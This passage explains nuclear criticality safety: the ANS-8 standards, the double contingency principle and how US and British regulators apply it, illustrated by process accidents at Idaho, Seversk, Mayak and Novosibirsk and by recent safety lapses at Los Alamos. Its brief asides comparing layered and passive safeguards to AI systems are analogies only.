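Some of the people who ran critical experiments saw that plant staff needed written guidance, and on their own initiative they began writing it with process experts. The first *Nuclear Safety Guide* was a classified Los Alamos report from 1956. An unclassified edition followed in 1957, with revisions in 1961 and 1978. According to a column on the Y-12 plant's own history, the 1958 accident there "launched development of international standards". The guide was already in print by then, but the accident may have added urgency to the later work on formal standards.

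Work on the first national standard began around 1960. The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (1998) traces its origins to a standard approved in 1964. A major revision in 1969 added subcritical limits, which are values for quantities such as mass that keep material safely below criticality. The standard's current successor, ANSI/ANS-8.1, includes the double contingency principle.

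In a 1972 essay that Schlesser reprints, Paxton argued that regulation should rest on standards written by professionals and should leave engineers more than one way to reach a safe result. He warned that rigid rules tend to produce awkward procedures, which encourage people to improvise. Shaking bottles by hand at Wood River Junction was one such procedure, and staff improvised a way round it.

The series now has 18 standards. These are the main ones for a plant:

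| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANSI/ANS-8.1 | Basic practice for work with fissile material outside reactors | 2014, reaffirmed 2023 |
| ANSI/ANS-8.3 | Alarm systems for criticality accidents | 2022 |
| ANSI/ANS-8.19 | Administration, including the duties of managers, supervisors and specialists | 2014, reaffirmed 2024 |
| ANSI/ANS-8.20 | Training for people whose work involves fissile material | 2025 |
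| ANSI/ANS-8.23 | Emergency planning and response at sites with a criticality alarm | 2019, reaffirmed 2024 |
| ANSI/ANS-8.24 | Validation, which means checking calculation methods against experiments | 2017, reaffirmed 2023 |

Volunteers write the standards and approve them by consensus, which can take a long time. The American Nuclear Society's *Two updated standards on criticality safety published* (2025) announced the first revision of the training standard, which dated from 1991. According to the society's status page, *ANS-8 Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards*, the working group gave notice of the revision in 2011, and a 2022 ballot split seven to seven before members agreed.

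The same page also covers ANSI/ANS-8.6, the standard for measuring in place how close a subcritical system is to criticality. The working group asked the standard's users for comments and received none. The society will withdraw the standard on its tenth anniversary, which appears to mean 2032, ten years after the last reaffirmation.

### How much credit the standards deserve

The dates in the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, together with a more recent chronology, give these counts of process accidents:

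| Period | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1956 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1957 to 1965 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 1966 to 1999 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2000 to 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No accidents were reported in roughly the first decade of work with significant quantities of fissile material, probably because there was little of it and plants were small. Around 1960, when production was growing fast, each of the two countries had about one accident a year. McLaughlin and colleagues put the later rate at about one every ten years. Russia's three accidents in 34 years fit that rate better than the worldwide total of six.

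The fall from 15 accidents in nine years to six in the next 34 is too large to be luck. The more recent chronology comes from Douglas Bowen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Domestic and International Consensus Standards for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, he writes that the rate fell because of the standards, although elsewhere in the paper he calls them an "invaluable contributor". The American dates fit his claim well. The first standard appeared in 1964, the year of the Wood River Junction accident, and the next American accident was in 1978. But all seven American accidents happened after the 1957 guide was published, so written guidance alone was not enough.

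McLaughlin and colleagues say the decline in accidents was "probably due to a combination" of the new rules and guidance and the attention of senior managers. Managers paid for specialist staff, more measurements of critical conditions and better vessels. In the Soviet Union, nearly all process vessels had unfavourable geometry before the first accident, because large vessels allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. The Soviet accident rate fell without the American standards, but other countries were writing their own guidance at about the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of standards. The NCSD Education Committee lists the ANS-8 series as a cause alongside better hazard assessment, sturdier design, shared lessons and stronger oversight.

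The accidents support the case for narrow vessels most directly, since such vessels would probably have prevented all three described above, whatever the workers had misunderstood. Standards may well have helped persuade companies to buy these vessels and hire specialists, but nobody can separate the effects with only 22 cases. Roy Reider, who had helped investigate the 1958 Los Alamos accident, told a course in 1973 that the accidents were too few to "permit any statistical analysis". He added that people mostly use accident statistics to make whatever comparison suits them.

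Nobody has reported a process accident since September 1999, when one occurred at Tokaimura, Japan. In 2020 the NCSD Education Committee listed it as the latest, and Bowen's 2025 chronology still has 22 accidents. At the 1966 to 1999 rate, the expected number of further accidents by 2025 would be four or five, and the chance of none would be about 1%. The rate has therefore probably fallen again, but some of the fall could reflect less work, because the counts aren't adjusted for how much fissile material people were handling.

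They also include only the accidents that people outside the plants have heard about. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos review described eight process accidents but did not include 12 Soviet ones that had already happened, the earliest in 1953.

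## The double contingency principle in ANSI/ANS-8.1

ANSI/ANS-8.1, the standard for basic practice in plants, requires staff to determine that the whole process will stay subcritical "under both normal and credible abnormal conditions" before they start a new operation with fissile material or change an existing one. Engineers call this the process analysis requirement. A credible abnormal condition is a departure from normal operation that the responsible staff judge possible, such as a leak, an overfilled container or a burst water pipe. The rule covers changes because even a small one can make a safe process unsafe, as happened at Wood River Junction when the supervisor let an operator use a wider vessel.

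The double contingency principle is one of seven technical practices in the standard that help staff meet this rule. It recommends designing a process so that a criticality accident would take "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions", each of which is a contingency. ANS (2026) quotes both the process analysis rule and the principle in a reply to a question about its standards. The rule uses "shall", which marks a requirement, while the principle uses "should", which marks a recommendation.

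A plant can therefore comply with the standard without following the principle, if its staff can show in some other way that the process will stay subcritical. The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run many nuclear sites, has its own standard for this analysis, *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations* (2007). According to the DOE standard, ANS-8.1 uses the weaker wording because staff cannot control two independent quantities in every process.

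In practice the rule and the principle overlap. The rule already requires the process to stay subcritical after any single credible failure, and analysts do not usually have to assume that several independent safeguards will fail together. A process that follows the principle will therefore normally meet the rule too, provided that the changes really are unlikely and independent.

### What the words mean

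The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial fuel plants, some of which had claimed to follow the principle while relying on weak administrative controls. NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) explains the principle's wording term by term.

An unlikely change is one that staff expect to happen rarely or never during the life of the plant. An event that happens regularly cannot count as a contingency and is usually a sign of a design fault. The NRC wants analysts to judge likelihood by objective features, such as the size of the margin or whether the surroundings could damage a control, and not by opinion alone.

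Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, and no single credible event could cause both. When one event could cause both, the result is a common-cause failure. The NRC's examples of this include related actions by the same person or with the same equipment. Someone who misreads a scale may misread it again when checking the result.

Changes are concurrent if the first is still in effect when the second happens, even if they begin at different times. *Criticality Safety* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), mentions a container loaded with twice the permitted amount and put into long-term storage. The mistake could go unnoticed for years, and a flood during that time would be the second change.

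The time it takes to find a fault therefore has a large effect on the risk. Suppose that two independent faults each start r times a year on average, and that each lasts t years before staff correct it. Either fault can come first, so when both are rare and short-lived they overlap about

2r²t

times a year. If each fault starts once in 50 years and lasts a day, they overlap about once in 460,000 years. If each lasts a year, they overlap about once in 1,250 years. If nobody ever finds either fault, there is about a 40% chance that both will be present by the end of a 50-year plant life.

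"Changes in process conditions" are changes in quantities that affect k, such as the mass of fissile material or the amount of water around it. The number of changes can differ from the number of controls. According to the NRC, one control may be enough if it is a very robust vessel of favourable geometry with no credible way to leak, corrode or bulge. A process with many possible routes to criticality will generally need more than two controls.

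### How an analyst applies the principle

An analyst first studies how the process normally runs. DOE recommends watching the work, if the process already exists, and reading the drawings and process descriptions. The analyst then estimates the normal range of each important quantity, including the variation that staff expect, and shows that the process is subcritical throughout that range.

The analyst next lists what could go wrong, such as a sprinkler going off, a glovebox rupturing or a storage rack collapsing. DOE recommends a systematic method, such as asking "what if" about each step or working out how each component could fail, and it wants the people who run the process to contribute. Where practical, the analyst should change the process to remove the problem. Otherwise, the analyst looks for controls that make it unlikely, starting with passive ones.

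DOE gives a sample table for a workstation, which runs roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Unlikely change | Controls that make it unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | One container holds twice its permitted load. | Workers review the limits before the job, weigh the material and check the mass before moving it. An independent operator verifies the mass before work begins. |
| Interaction between units | Two containers touch at one workstation, right beside two touching at the next. | Workers review the limits before the job and take only one container at a time from the rack at each workstation. The rack holds at most three containers and can withstand an earthquake. |

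The mass row has four controls, but they count as only one contingency because they all guard against the same change. The analyst still has to show that the process would stay subcritical, with a margin, if an overloaded container turned up, and must show the same for the four touching containers.

The analyst still has to check whether one event could cause both changes. An earthquake might push containers together, but it wouldn't put extra material in one of them. A skipped review of the limits is more worrying, because that review appears in both rows. Workers who had forgotten the limits might overload a container and take too many out of the rack. The analyst would want to know that the other controls could prevent this without the review.

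The NRC also lists controls that it considers too weak to count, such as asking an operator to judge the concentration of a solution from a change in colour, or to confirm that a tank is "essentially empty". Both recall the mistakes at Y-12 over the yellow liquid and the supposedly clean tanks.

Separate samples drawn by two operators are not enough on their own either, because it is hard to make the samples completely independent. The NRC is willing to accept a transfer into a wide vessel if the laboratory also analyses the samples by different methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector in the pipe can shut a valve automatically.

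Some engineered controls also fail the test. A double-walled vessel of a type known to leak does not qualify if staff cannot detect liquid between the walls, because the inner wall could fail long before anyone noticed. The NRC does accept a narrow column over a shallow basin that would keep any leaked solution in a safe shape, as long as people are always nearby to see the leak or someone inspects the equipment regularly.

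### What a shared cause does to the odds

A simple calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose two upsets each have a probability of 1 in 100 over some period, and an accident requires both. If they are independent, the probability of both is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Now suppose there is also an event, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that causes both upsets at once. The total is then about

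1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 11/10,000,

which is 11 times larger. The shared cause is ten times less likely than either upset, yet it accounts for about ten-elevenths of the risk.

Better controls of the same kind would barely help. If engineers made each upset ten times less likely, the chance of both happening independently would drop to 1 in a million, but the total chance of both would fall by only about 9%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would cut the total by about 45%. This is why the NRC prefers diverse controls, which limit either two different quantities or one quantity in different ways. The same arithmetic applies to layered safeguards on an AI system if they share a weakness.

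These probabilities are invented, and analysts rarely have real ones. DOE warns that assigning numbers to events is "not usually justifiable" because reliable statistics are scarce, and says analysts who do so should cite references. It still accepts quantitative methods as one way to identify possible upsets.

An accident at Windscale in Britain on 24 August 1970 shows how much a calculation could leave out. The plant recovered plutonium from scrap, and staff thought its controls were very effective. Each batch of solution passed through a vessel and then a deep trap in the pipework, which prevented contamination from flowing back. Solvent had got into the vessel, and because it was lighter than the solution, the trap held it there for months, perhaps as long as two years. The solvent took up a little plutonium from each passing batch until there was a brief excursion. The two people in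 the plant each received at most about 2 rad.

Investigators knew which vessel was involved, but they had to inspect the inside with fibre optics and build a transparent model to work out what had happened. McLaughlin and colleagues give this as an example of why it is impracticable to calculate the probability of an accident in a particular process. The trap was a safety feature that caused the accident while working as intended, so an analyst who considered only how it might fail would have missed the danger.

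### Idaho, 17 October 1978

The last American process accident happened in 1978 at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, which recovered enriched uranium from used reactor fuel. The plant's 1974 safety analysis had identified the hazard, but the analysts believed an accident would require two failures when it required only one.

The plant separated uranium from waste by bringing a watery solution into contact with an oily solvent in tall columns. In the first column, the solvent picked up the uranium and left most of the radioactive waste in the water. In the second, fresh water washed the remaining waste out of the solvent. Aluminium nitrate in this water kept nearly all the uranium in the solvent, and the water carried the little uranium that it picked up back to the first column.

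If the aluminium nitrate became too dilute, the water would take much more uranium out of the solvent and carry some of it back to the first column. There the solvent would pick it up and return it to the second column. Uranium would build up in this loop, including in the wide section at the bottom of the second column.

A leaking valve had been letting water into the tank where staff prepared the aluminium nitrate solution for about a month. By the time of the accident, the solution was at about a ninth of its proper strength. Several safeguards could have revealed the leak:

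- The preparation tank had an alarm for low density, but it was out of order.
- A second density alarm, for the tank that fed the column, appeared on the plant's official drawings, but nobody had installed it.
- A recorder tracked the level in the preparation tank, but it ran out of paper on 29 September and nobody replaced the paper until after the accident. The leak was so slow that staff would have needed several days of the chart to see it.
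- The current procedure required staff to take a sample before transferring the solution. The workers had an older version without this step.

Staff also transferred noticeably more solution than the preparation tank should have held, and nobody asked where the extra had come from. The operating staff had become much less experienced over the previous two years. A sample taken on 27 September, nearly three weeks before the accident, was already weak enough for the water to start taking up extra uranium.

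On the evening of 17 October, staff refilled the feed tank with the weak solution. About an hour and a half later, an operator had trouble controlling the second column and lowered the pressure, which sent more water back to the first column. At about 8.40 p.m. a radiation monitor in the plant's chimney sounded, followed by other alarms. The shift supervisor ordered an evacuation at 9.03, and everyone was out within three minutes.

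The column held about ten times its usual amount of uranium. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) says the chain reaction lasted about half an hour. Before leaving, the operator had shut off the flow into the columns but left their mixing mechanism running, and this probably spread out the uranium and ended the reaction. Nobody received a significant dose, because the columns were behind shielding. The equipment was undamaged, but the plant had a long and expensive shutdown.

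The 1974 analysts had recognised that dilute aluminium nitrate could lead to criticality, but wrongly assumed that the solution would also have to stop flowing. McLaughlin and colleagues criticise the evaluation process as "excessively focused on the physics of subcriticality" rather than on assessing risk. The analysts could have found the mistake by assuming that only the dilution had happened and tracing where the uranium would go. In its guidance, the NRC now asks for much the same check, since a plant that relies on double contingency must show that the process stays subcritical after either change alone.

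The alarms, the recorder and the samples all guarded against the same change, so together they made up one contingency, and someone who counted them separately might have overestimated the plant's protection. They were probably not independent of each other either. Poor upkeep could explain the broken alarm, the empty recorder and the outdated procedure, and the same neglect let the leak continue for a month. The plant later installed redundant sensors and automatic controls, and put more effort into maintenance and training.

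### Three regulators

The principle is a recommendation in ANSI/ANS-8.1, but regulators have given it more force:

| | NRC | DOE | ONR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the principle | Designers of new plants and processes must follow it, and many older plants promise to in their licences. | Analysts must document that the process meets it. | Safety cases should follow it where practicable. |
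| Meaning of "unlikely" | Staff expect it rarely or never in the plant's life. | Staff expect it no more than once in the plant's life. | Nobody could foresee it happening more than once in 50 years. |
| Exceptions | The plant must show convincingly that strict compliance is impracticable. | DOE may approve them. | Inspectors judge each case. |

Three provisions of the NRC's regulations, in 10 CFR Part 70, apply to criticality accidents. Section 70.61(b) requires plants to make any credible high-consequence accident "highly unlikely" or limit the harm it could do. A criticality accident usually counts as high-consequence because a nearby worker could receive more than 100 rem. Section 70.61(d) requires every process to stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin, and makes prevention the main protection. Without Section 70.61(d), a plant could accept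 a criticality accident as long as shielding kept doses below the limits. Section 70.64(a)(9) contains the double contingency requirement for new plants and processes.

The first two provisions overlap because of a dispute with the industry. While the NRC was writing the rules, companies asked it not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events and not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. NRC staff removed the explicit mention of criticality from 70.61(b) and created 70.61(d), hoping to satisfy both sides, but the final wording left criticality accidents subject to both provisions. The staff argued that the likelihood of an accident is never zero, so even a rule requiring processes to stay subcritical implies some acceptable likelihood, which they thought should be "highly unlikely". They also cautioned that "unlikely" means something different in the double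 contingency principle than in the rule for less serious accidents.

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed extensive changes to its rules for fuel plants. The Part 70 changes described in ANS's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) cover when companies can start construction and how plants in a DOE pilot programme can move into commercial operation.

DOE sets the rules for its own sites through orders. In Order 420.1C, DOE (2012) made the ANS-8 standards compulsory unless it approved an alternative, and a later amendment did the same for the 2017 edition of DOE's guidelines. DOE has since replaced that order with *Facility Safety* (2026), which also covers criticality safety. DOE says a review of the 2017 guidelines found no essential updates.

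Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treat double contingency as one test among several. They also expect companies to determine the protection each possible fault needs, estimate probabilities where useful, and reduce the overall risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, so a process that meets the principle may still need more protection. ONR also allows some flexibility to use less cautious limits on fissile material in long-term waste storage. Very cautious limits can mean more packages, and preparing and handling them may expose workers to more radiation. ONR wants companies to weigh that harm against the risk of criticality.

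British Nuclear Fuels sometimes found the principle hard to apply. Its 1995 paper, *Application of the double-contingency principle within BNFL*, discusses problem areas and possible solutions.

### Arguments over two words

DOE and the NRC disagree about whether the two changes must involve different quantities. DOE reads the principle as calling for control of two independent quantities. If staff control only one and an accident is credible, the process does not meet the principle and needs DOE's approval. The NRC prefers control of two quantities but does not require it. For example, it would accept a glovebox where staff control only the mass, if two people check each addition and an accident could happen only after they exceeded the limit several times.

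The word "unlikely" leaves a lot to judgement. DOE's definition relies on "commonly acceptable engineering judgment", while the NRC asks for objective evidence about the controls. ONR's figure of 50 years is more precise, but it is a modest standard for a single event. ONR adds that a frequently repeated operation, such as moving fissile material, may need several safeguards to make one mistake unlikely. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 moves would happen about once every two years in a plant that makes 5,000 moves a year.

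The word "credible" matters more, because it determines which events the binding rule covers. If staff judge an event not credible, they don't have to show that the process would stay subcritical after it. ANSI/ANS-8.1 does not define the word. Under an appendix, the criticality safety staff, supervisors and other professionals involved decide what is credible, and their answers may vary between processes and sites. Managers may also accept a higher likelihood of an accident where shielding and confinement protect people, and under ANSI/ANS-8.10 they may then require only one unlikely change.

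The NRC recognises three grounds for calling an event not credible. An external event qualifies if its frequency is cautiously estimated at less than once in a million years. A process upset qualifies if it would require many unlikely human actions or errors for which nobody has a reason or motive, or if there is a convincing physical argument that it is impossible or extremely unlikely.

Double contingency alone doesn't guarantee that accidents will be anywhere near as rare as once in a million years. By the formula above, two independent faults that each start once in 50 years would coincide that rarely only if staff corrected each one within about 11 hours. DOE likewise regards "not credible" as a stricter standard than double contingency. It tells analysts not to declare an accident not credible just because it would take, for instance, three contingencies or the failure of four controls.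 They must explain why it could not credibly happen in that particular process. British inspectors may ask for further evidence when a company makes such a claim.

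## Two Siberian plants, 1978 and 1997: a mass limit and a geometry limit that failed

The double contingency principle does not specify which controls to use, but engineers prefer passive controls to active ones and rank administrative controls last. The IAEA ranks a process that is inherently safe without added controls above all three. It counts mass limits that operators enforce as administrative controls.

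ANSI/ANS-8.1 states the same preference. The version that CNSC adapted for Canada says that, where practicable, "reliance should be placed on equipment design in which dimensions are limited" instead of on administrative controls. "Should" again marks a recommendation, but the same paragraph uses "shall" to require that staff verify every dimension they rely on, such as a vessel's width, before work begins and control it afterwards.

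Passive controls work without anyone's attention. The IAEA says they are also very reliable, cover a broad range of accidents and need little support from operating staff, provided that somebody manages their ageing. It says the reliability of a safeguard that depends on people can be very difficult to quantify, but it still regards a combination of engineered and administrative measures as essential. The nearest equivalent in an AI test is the difference between a computer with no network connection and a rule against using a connected computer's network.

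### Why a mass limit depends on counting

A narrow tank lets neutrons escape however busy the operators are. A mass limit usually works only if somebody keeps count, because the container often has room for more material than the limit allows. Before adding a piece, the operator has to know what it weighs, what is already inside and whether a colleague has added anything since the last check. That information comes from scales, labels, records and memory, and any of them can be wrong. The exception is a container too small to hold more than the limit, which enforces the limit physically.

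Designers can allow for miscounting by setting the limit well below the critical mass. If a container would become critical at mass M and the limit is M/n, the contents stay subcritical until the load reaches n times the limit. To choose n, designers therefore have to predict how badly people might miscount. The IAEA suggests a limit low enough that an accidental overload does not lead to criticality, and warns that designers may also have to consider several overloads.

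### The Siberian Chemical Combine, 13 December 1978

At the Siberian Chemical Combine in Seversk, seven operators handled plutonium ingots in 16 connected gloveboxes. They moved and stored the ingots in containers lined with a neutron absorber. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the containers exchanged so few neutrons that the plant did not need to control how many stood in a glovebox or how staff arranged them. The designers had thus used an engineered control for the effect of one container on another, but relied on a rule for the contents of each container.

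In most of the building, the rule allowed up to two ingots in a container, within a limit on their total mass. At the workstations where the accident happened, it allowed only one, whatever its mass. But each container could hold enough ingots to exceed a critical mass. The designers assumed that the operators were too skilled and disciplined to ignore the limits or load more than twice the permitted amount.

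On 13 December, Operator A had written instructions to move six finished ingots out of the glovebox and bring in six new ones. He moved two out and two in, as instructed. Then, under pressure to finish quickly, he asked Operator B to help. This broke the plant's rules, which required operators to keep to their assigned tasks even if a colleague wanted help.

Operator A told Operator B to remove two particular ingots from their containers and put new ones in their place. B had no written instructions. B instead moved a different ingot into a container that already held one, then put a new ingot in the container that was now empty.

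Operator A had gone to do something else. When he returned, he assumed B had done as he asked and did not check. He mistook the two ingots that B should have removed for the new ones, and began moving them into the container that already held two. As he put in the fourth ingot, he felt sudden heat near his hands and arms and saw a flash. The container held four times as many ingots as the workstation's rule allowed, and about 2.7 times the mass that the building's general rule allowed.

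The burst ended at once because the metal expanded and the fourth ingot came out. Operator A could not clearly remember whether he had pulled it out or the expansion had thrown it out. After the alarm sounded, he took two more ingots out of the container.

His whole-body dose was about 250 rad, but his arms and hands received more than 2,000 rad. Surgeons amputated his arms up to the elbows, and his eyesight later deteriorated. Seven other people received between 5 and 60 rad.

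Operator B's mistake left two ingots in a container where the rule allowed one, an error of the size the designers had expected. Operator A then added two more, which would have broken the rule even if the container had been empty. The two twofold errors affected the same container, and they were not independent, since both arose from one rushed job. The container also stood behind others, so it was hard to see what was inside.

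Written instructions might have prevented B's mistake, but A had instructions and did not follow them. A container with room for only one ingot would have blocked B's first wrong move even if no one had noticed it.

### What favourable geometry costs

Managers had reasons to prefer larger vessels. McLaughlin and colleagues note that favourable geometry was expensive and had drawbacks for production. Even so, after an accident at Mayak in December 1965 caused 11 excursions in one vessel, the plant replaced about 94% of the equipment in the affected process over the next two to three years.

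Simple geometry explains much of the cost. A long cylinder of radius r and height h has a wall area of 2πrh and a volume of πr²h, so its wall area per unit of volume is

2πrh/(πr²h) = 2/r.

Halving a tank's radius doubles the surface area per litre through which neutrons can escape, but cuts the tank's volume to a quarter. To keep the same capacity at the same height, a plant would need four narrow tanks for every wide one, with extra pipes, valves and floor space.

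ANSI/ANS-8.1 notes this problem, and CNSC's Canadian adaptation describes limits on a single quantity as "inconveniently and uneconomically small" for many purposes. A plant can use larger vessels if it also limits a second quantity, such as concentration, but then staff have to control both.

Even after Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their wide vessels, some were still available to workers. On 10 December 1968 a shift supervisor at Mayak learned that a tank contained about 20% more plutonium than its limit. Sampling showed that organic liquid, which the next stage of the plant could not treat, was floating on top. The supervisor had operators draw this layer into a glass bottle and pour it into a wider vessel meant for very dilute waste. Regulations strictly prohibited both the improvised equipment and this use of the vessel.

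The vessel became critical while an operator was emptying the bottle for the second time. Everyone evacuated, but the supervisor insisted on returning. He tricked the radiation control supervisor into leaving him, entered the room and apparently tried to move the vessel or empty it into a drain. This caused a larger burst, and he died about a month later. The operator survived but lost both legs and one hand.

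The excess in the original tank had not caused an excursion. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one fatal accident to a supervisor who was too anxious to get a process back within its limits before managers found out. They want companies and regulators to encourage people to report such problems, even if that means punishing less.

### Safe alone, critical together

Replacing one wide tank with several narrow ones also creates a new problem, because neighbouring tanks exchange neutrons. Suppose that each fission causes an average of k₁ fissions in its own vessel and c in every other vessel. For n identical vessels that are all equally close to one another, the multiplication factor of the group is

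k = k₁ + (n − 1)c.

If k₁ is 0.85 and c is 0.02, two vessels together have a k of 0.87, and nine have 1.01. These numbers are invented, and nine real vessels could not all be the same distance apart. But McLaughlin and colleagues warn more generally that, with enough interaction, a group of favourable-geometry vessels can always become critical.

Plants prevent this by keeping vessels apart or putting neutron absorbers between them. The order of preference applies here too, since workers can push containers together unless something holds them in place. The IAEA therefore recommends fixing the distance by engineered means, such as storage racks, wherever practicable.

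Limits for single containers can also mislead people who plan storage. In 2007 the company running Los Alamos found that storage rooms in its plutonium vault could become critical with amounts of material its own rules permitted.

### Novosibirsk, 15 May 1997

The Novosibirsk plant made fuel rods from highly enriched uranium. Near the end of the process, workers dipped the rods in alkali, water and acid to remove tiny surface defects. The dipping also removed a little uranium. Workers drained the used liquids into a collection vessel and pumped them through about 100 metres of pipe to two tall, flat tanks. According to the plant's records, the collection vessel and both tanks had favourable geometry, so nobody measured the uranium in the liquids. The building had no equipment to measure it.

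Staff moved liquid in and out of the tanks up to 300 times a year. Over many years, some uranium settled at the bottom, and part of it hardened into a crust. The plant's accounts did not reveal the loss because they covered the whole building as a single area, and each batch lost little by comparison.

In 1996 staff opened the collection vessel and found a deposit that had been forming for more than ten years. They gradually dissolved it but did not search the pipes or the two tanks for other deposits. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety limits for that equipment, which did not require monitoring for uranium.

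By then, the tanks no longer met the conditions that had made them safe. In the mid-1980s, without consulting the regulator, the plant had switched to uranium about two and a half times as enriched as it had approved the tanks for. The tanks had also bulged, despite steel rods inside meant to keep their walls the right distance apart. After the accident, investigators built a large device to measure the tanks and found that, near the deposits, they were on average about 17% thicker than designed, and up to 32% thicker at some points. The cause is unknown, but investigators suspected that the walls had moved gradually over many years.

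A flat tank of thickness t has a surface area of 2/t per unit of volume, if its edges are ignored. A 17% increase in thickness therefore reduces the surface area per litre by about 15%, and a 32% increase reduces it by about 24%. Fewer neutrons could escape where the tank bulged, and most of the crust lay in those places.

On the morning of 15 May 1997, an operator finished a batch of rods and pumped the liquids to the tanks in the usual way. The alarm sounded at 10:55 a.m. and everyone left. The response team pumped in a solution of boric acid, which contains the neutron absorber boron, but the tanks became critical again that evening and four more times by 1 p.m. the next day. The team then circulated a concentrated lithium chloride solution through the tanks, which ended the excursions. Lithium also absorbs neutrons, and lithium chloride dissolves much more readily than boric acid.

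Nobody received a significant dose, but the plant stayed closed for about three months. It replaced the tanks and began checking regularly for uranium deposits and changes in shape.

At first, the investigators could not explain how the tanks had become critical. The liquid held less than a tenth of the uranium needed according to the design calculations, and even with the crust the total was less than a fifth. But those calculations assumed straight walls, and by 1997 none of the plant's tanks had straight walls.

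The problem at Novosibirsk was that staff trusted the tanks' shape so completely that they took none of the measurements that could have shown the uranium building up. The operator made no mistake on the day of the accident comparable to those made in 1978. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that complacency may have contributed, along with the failure of the vessels.

The IAEA's advice addresses this weakness, warning that passive components can degrade and that people can make mistakes when installing or maintaining them. Its administrative measures include periodic checks that vessels still have a favourable geometry. A passive control therefore also depends on people in the long run, but they have to remember occasional inspections instead of counting correctly on every shift.

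The Novosibirsk accident does not overturn the order of preference. Of the 22 process accidents, McLaughlin and colleagues cite only this one as an example of a favourable-geometry vessel failing. They do not say how many such vessels were in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their review.

### The Los Alamos plutonium facility since 2011

Staff at PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, examine and make the cores of nuclear weapons. In August 2011 technicians there broke criticality rules by placing eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them. No excursion occurred, but only a rule had been keeping the rods apart. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) recorded the incident as a management concern about criticality safety.

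Journalists at the Center for Public Integrity, an American non-profit, found that the problems went back further. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* counts more than 40 reports between 2005 and 2016 that criticised criticality safety at the laboratory, some of them from its own staff. The company running the laboratory also had more than 100 operations that still lacked an updated safety evaluation, partly because it was short of specialists.

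The facility recorded 15 violations of its criticality rules in the first half of 2013, about as many as in each of the previous two full years. The increase could reflect more reporting rather than less safe work, but federal safety staff had also found material stored in breach of the limits, and the laboratory stopped work in that room. On 27 June 2013 the director extended the pause to fissile material operations across the facility. DOE's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) refers to "significant weaknesses" in criticality safety and the conduct of operations.

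The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reports that, because of the shutdown, the laboratory went about four years without taking apart ageing weapon cores for tests or making new ones. An internal estimate in 2013 put the lost productivity at more than a million dollars a day. Managers who find engineered controls expensive have to weigh their cost against losses like these.

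DOE took formal action against the company in August 2015. Bradley and Tabirian (2015) reported in *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS* that DOE considered the criticality violations to be of "high safety significance". The trade news service ExchangeMonitor (2021) reported that DOE still found deficiencies in 2021, but none that posed a credible risk of a criticality accident, because the facility had independent controls and extra margin in its evaluations.

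More recent findings come from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal body with inspectors at Los Alamos. *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending February 28, 2025* (2025) describes an item whose mass did not match its documents. Someone had accidentally swapped its documents with those of a similar item that staff had already processed. The review found both items in a safe configuration, but the operator who processed the earlier item would have relied on the wrong mass.

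DNFSB has also looked at the facility's wider safety systems. In its *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), the board asked for annual briefings until the laboratory completed a list of outstanding projects.

In early 2026, in parts of the facility with plutonium solutions, staff found toolboxes, buckets and carts that could hold too much liquid. If a pipe leaked, the solution could collect in one of them in an unsafe shape, much as it had in the drum at Y-12. The IAEA advises analysts to consider the similar danger that workers may catch a leak in whatever container is at hand.

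No nuclear material was involved. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 27, 2026* (2026), the lapse was in the lowest category and within the bounds of the safety analysis. Workers removed some of the items and drilled holes in the others, so a drilled bucket cannot collect a leak even if someone later forgets why it should not be there.

A few months later, workers practising container inspections found a glovebox that broke two volume limits. Based on figures in DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), the total volume of the containers was only about 0.3% over its limit, but one container was 29% over the limit for a single container. Earlier inspectors had overlooked a bottle of cleaning solution and had not counted the outer container around some small vials. This violation was also in the lowest category,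 but it had lasted about two months, which was plenty of time for a second fault to occur alongside it.

The facility's managers discussed making the posted limits easier to read, which would help people count correctly. They also discussed using different containers, since smaller ones could make it impossible to exceed the per-container limit.

Judging by the inspectors' reports, none of these recent lapses came close to causing an accident, and facility staff found each problem themselves. But the amount of work is growing. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, approved a new safety basis in February as the laboratory prepared to expand its plutonium operations.

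The agency's local office oversees the contractor's safety work. In May 2026 it had only about 75% of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people within months, many of them from safety oversight. DNFSB's inspectors noted that even the planned number did not account for how much busier the site had become.

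## Tokaimura, 1999: an accident the licence called not credible

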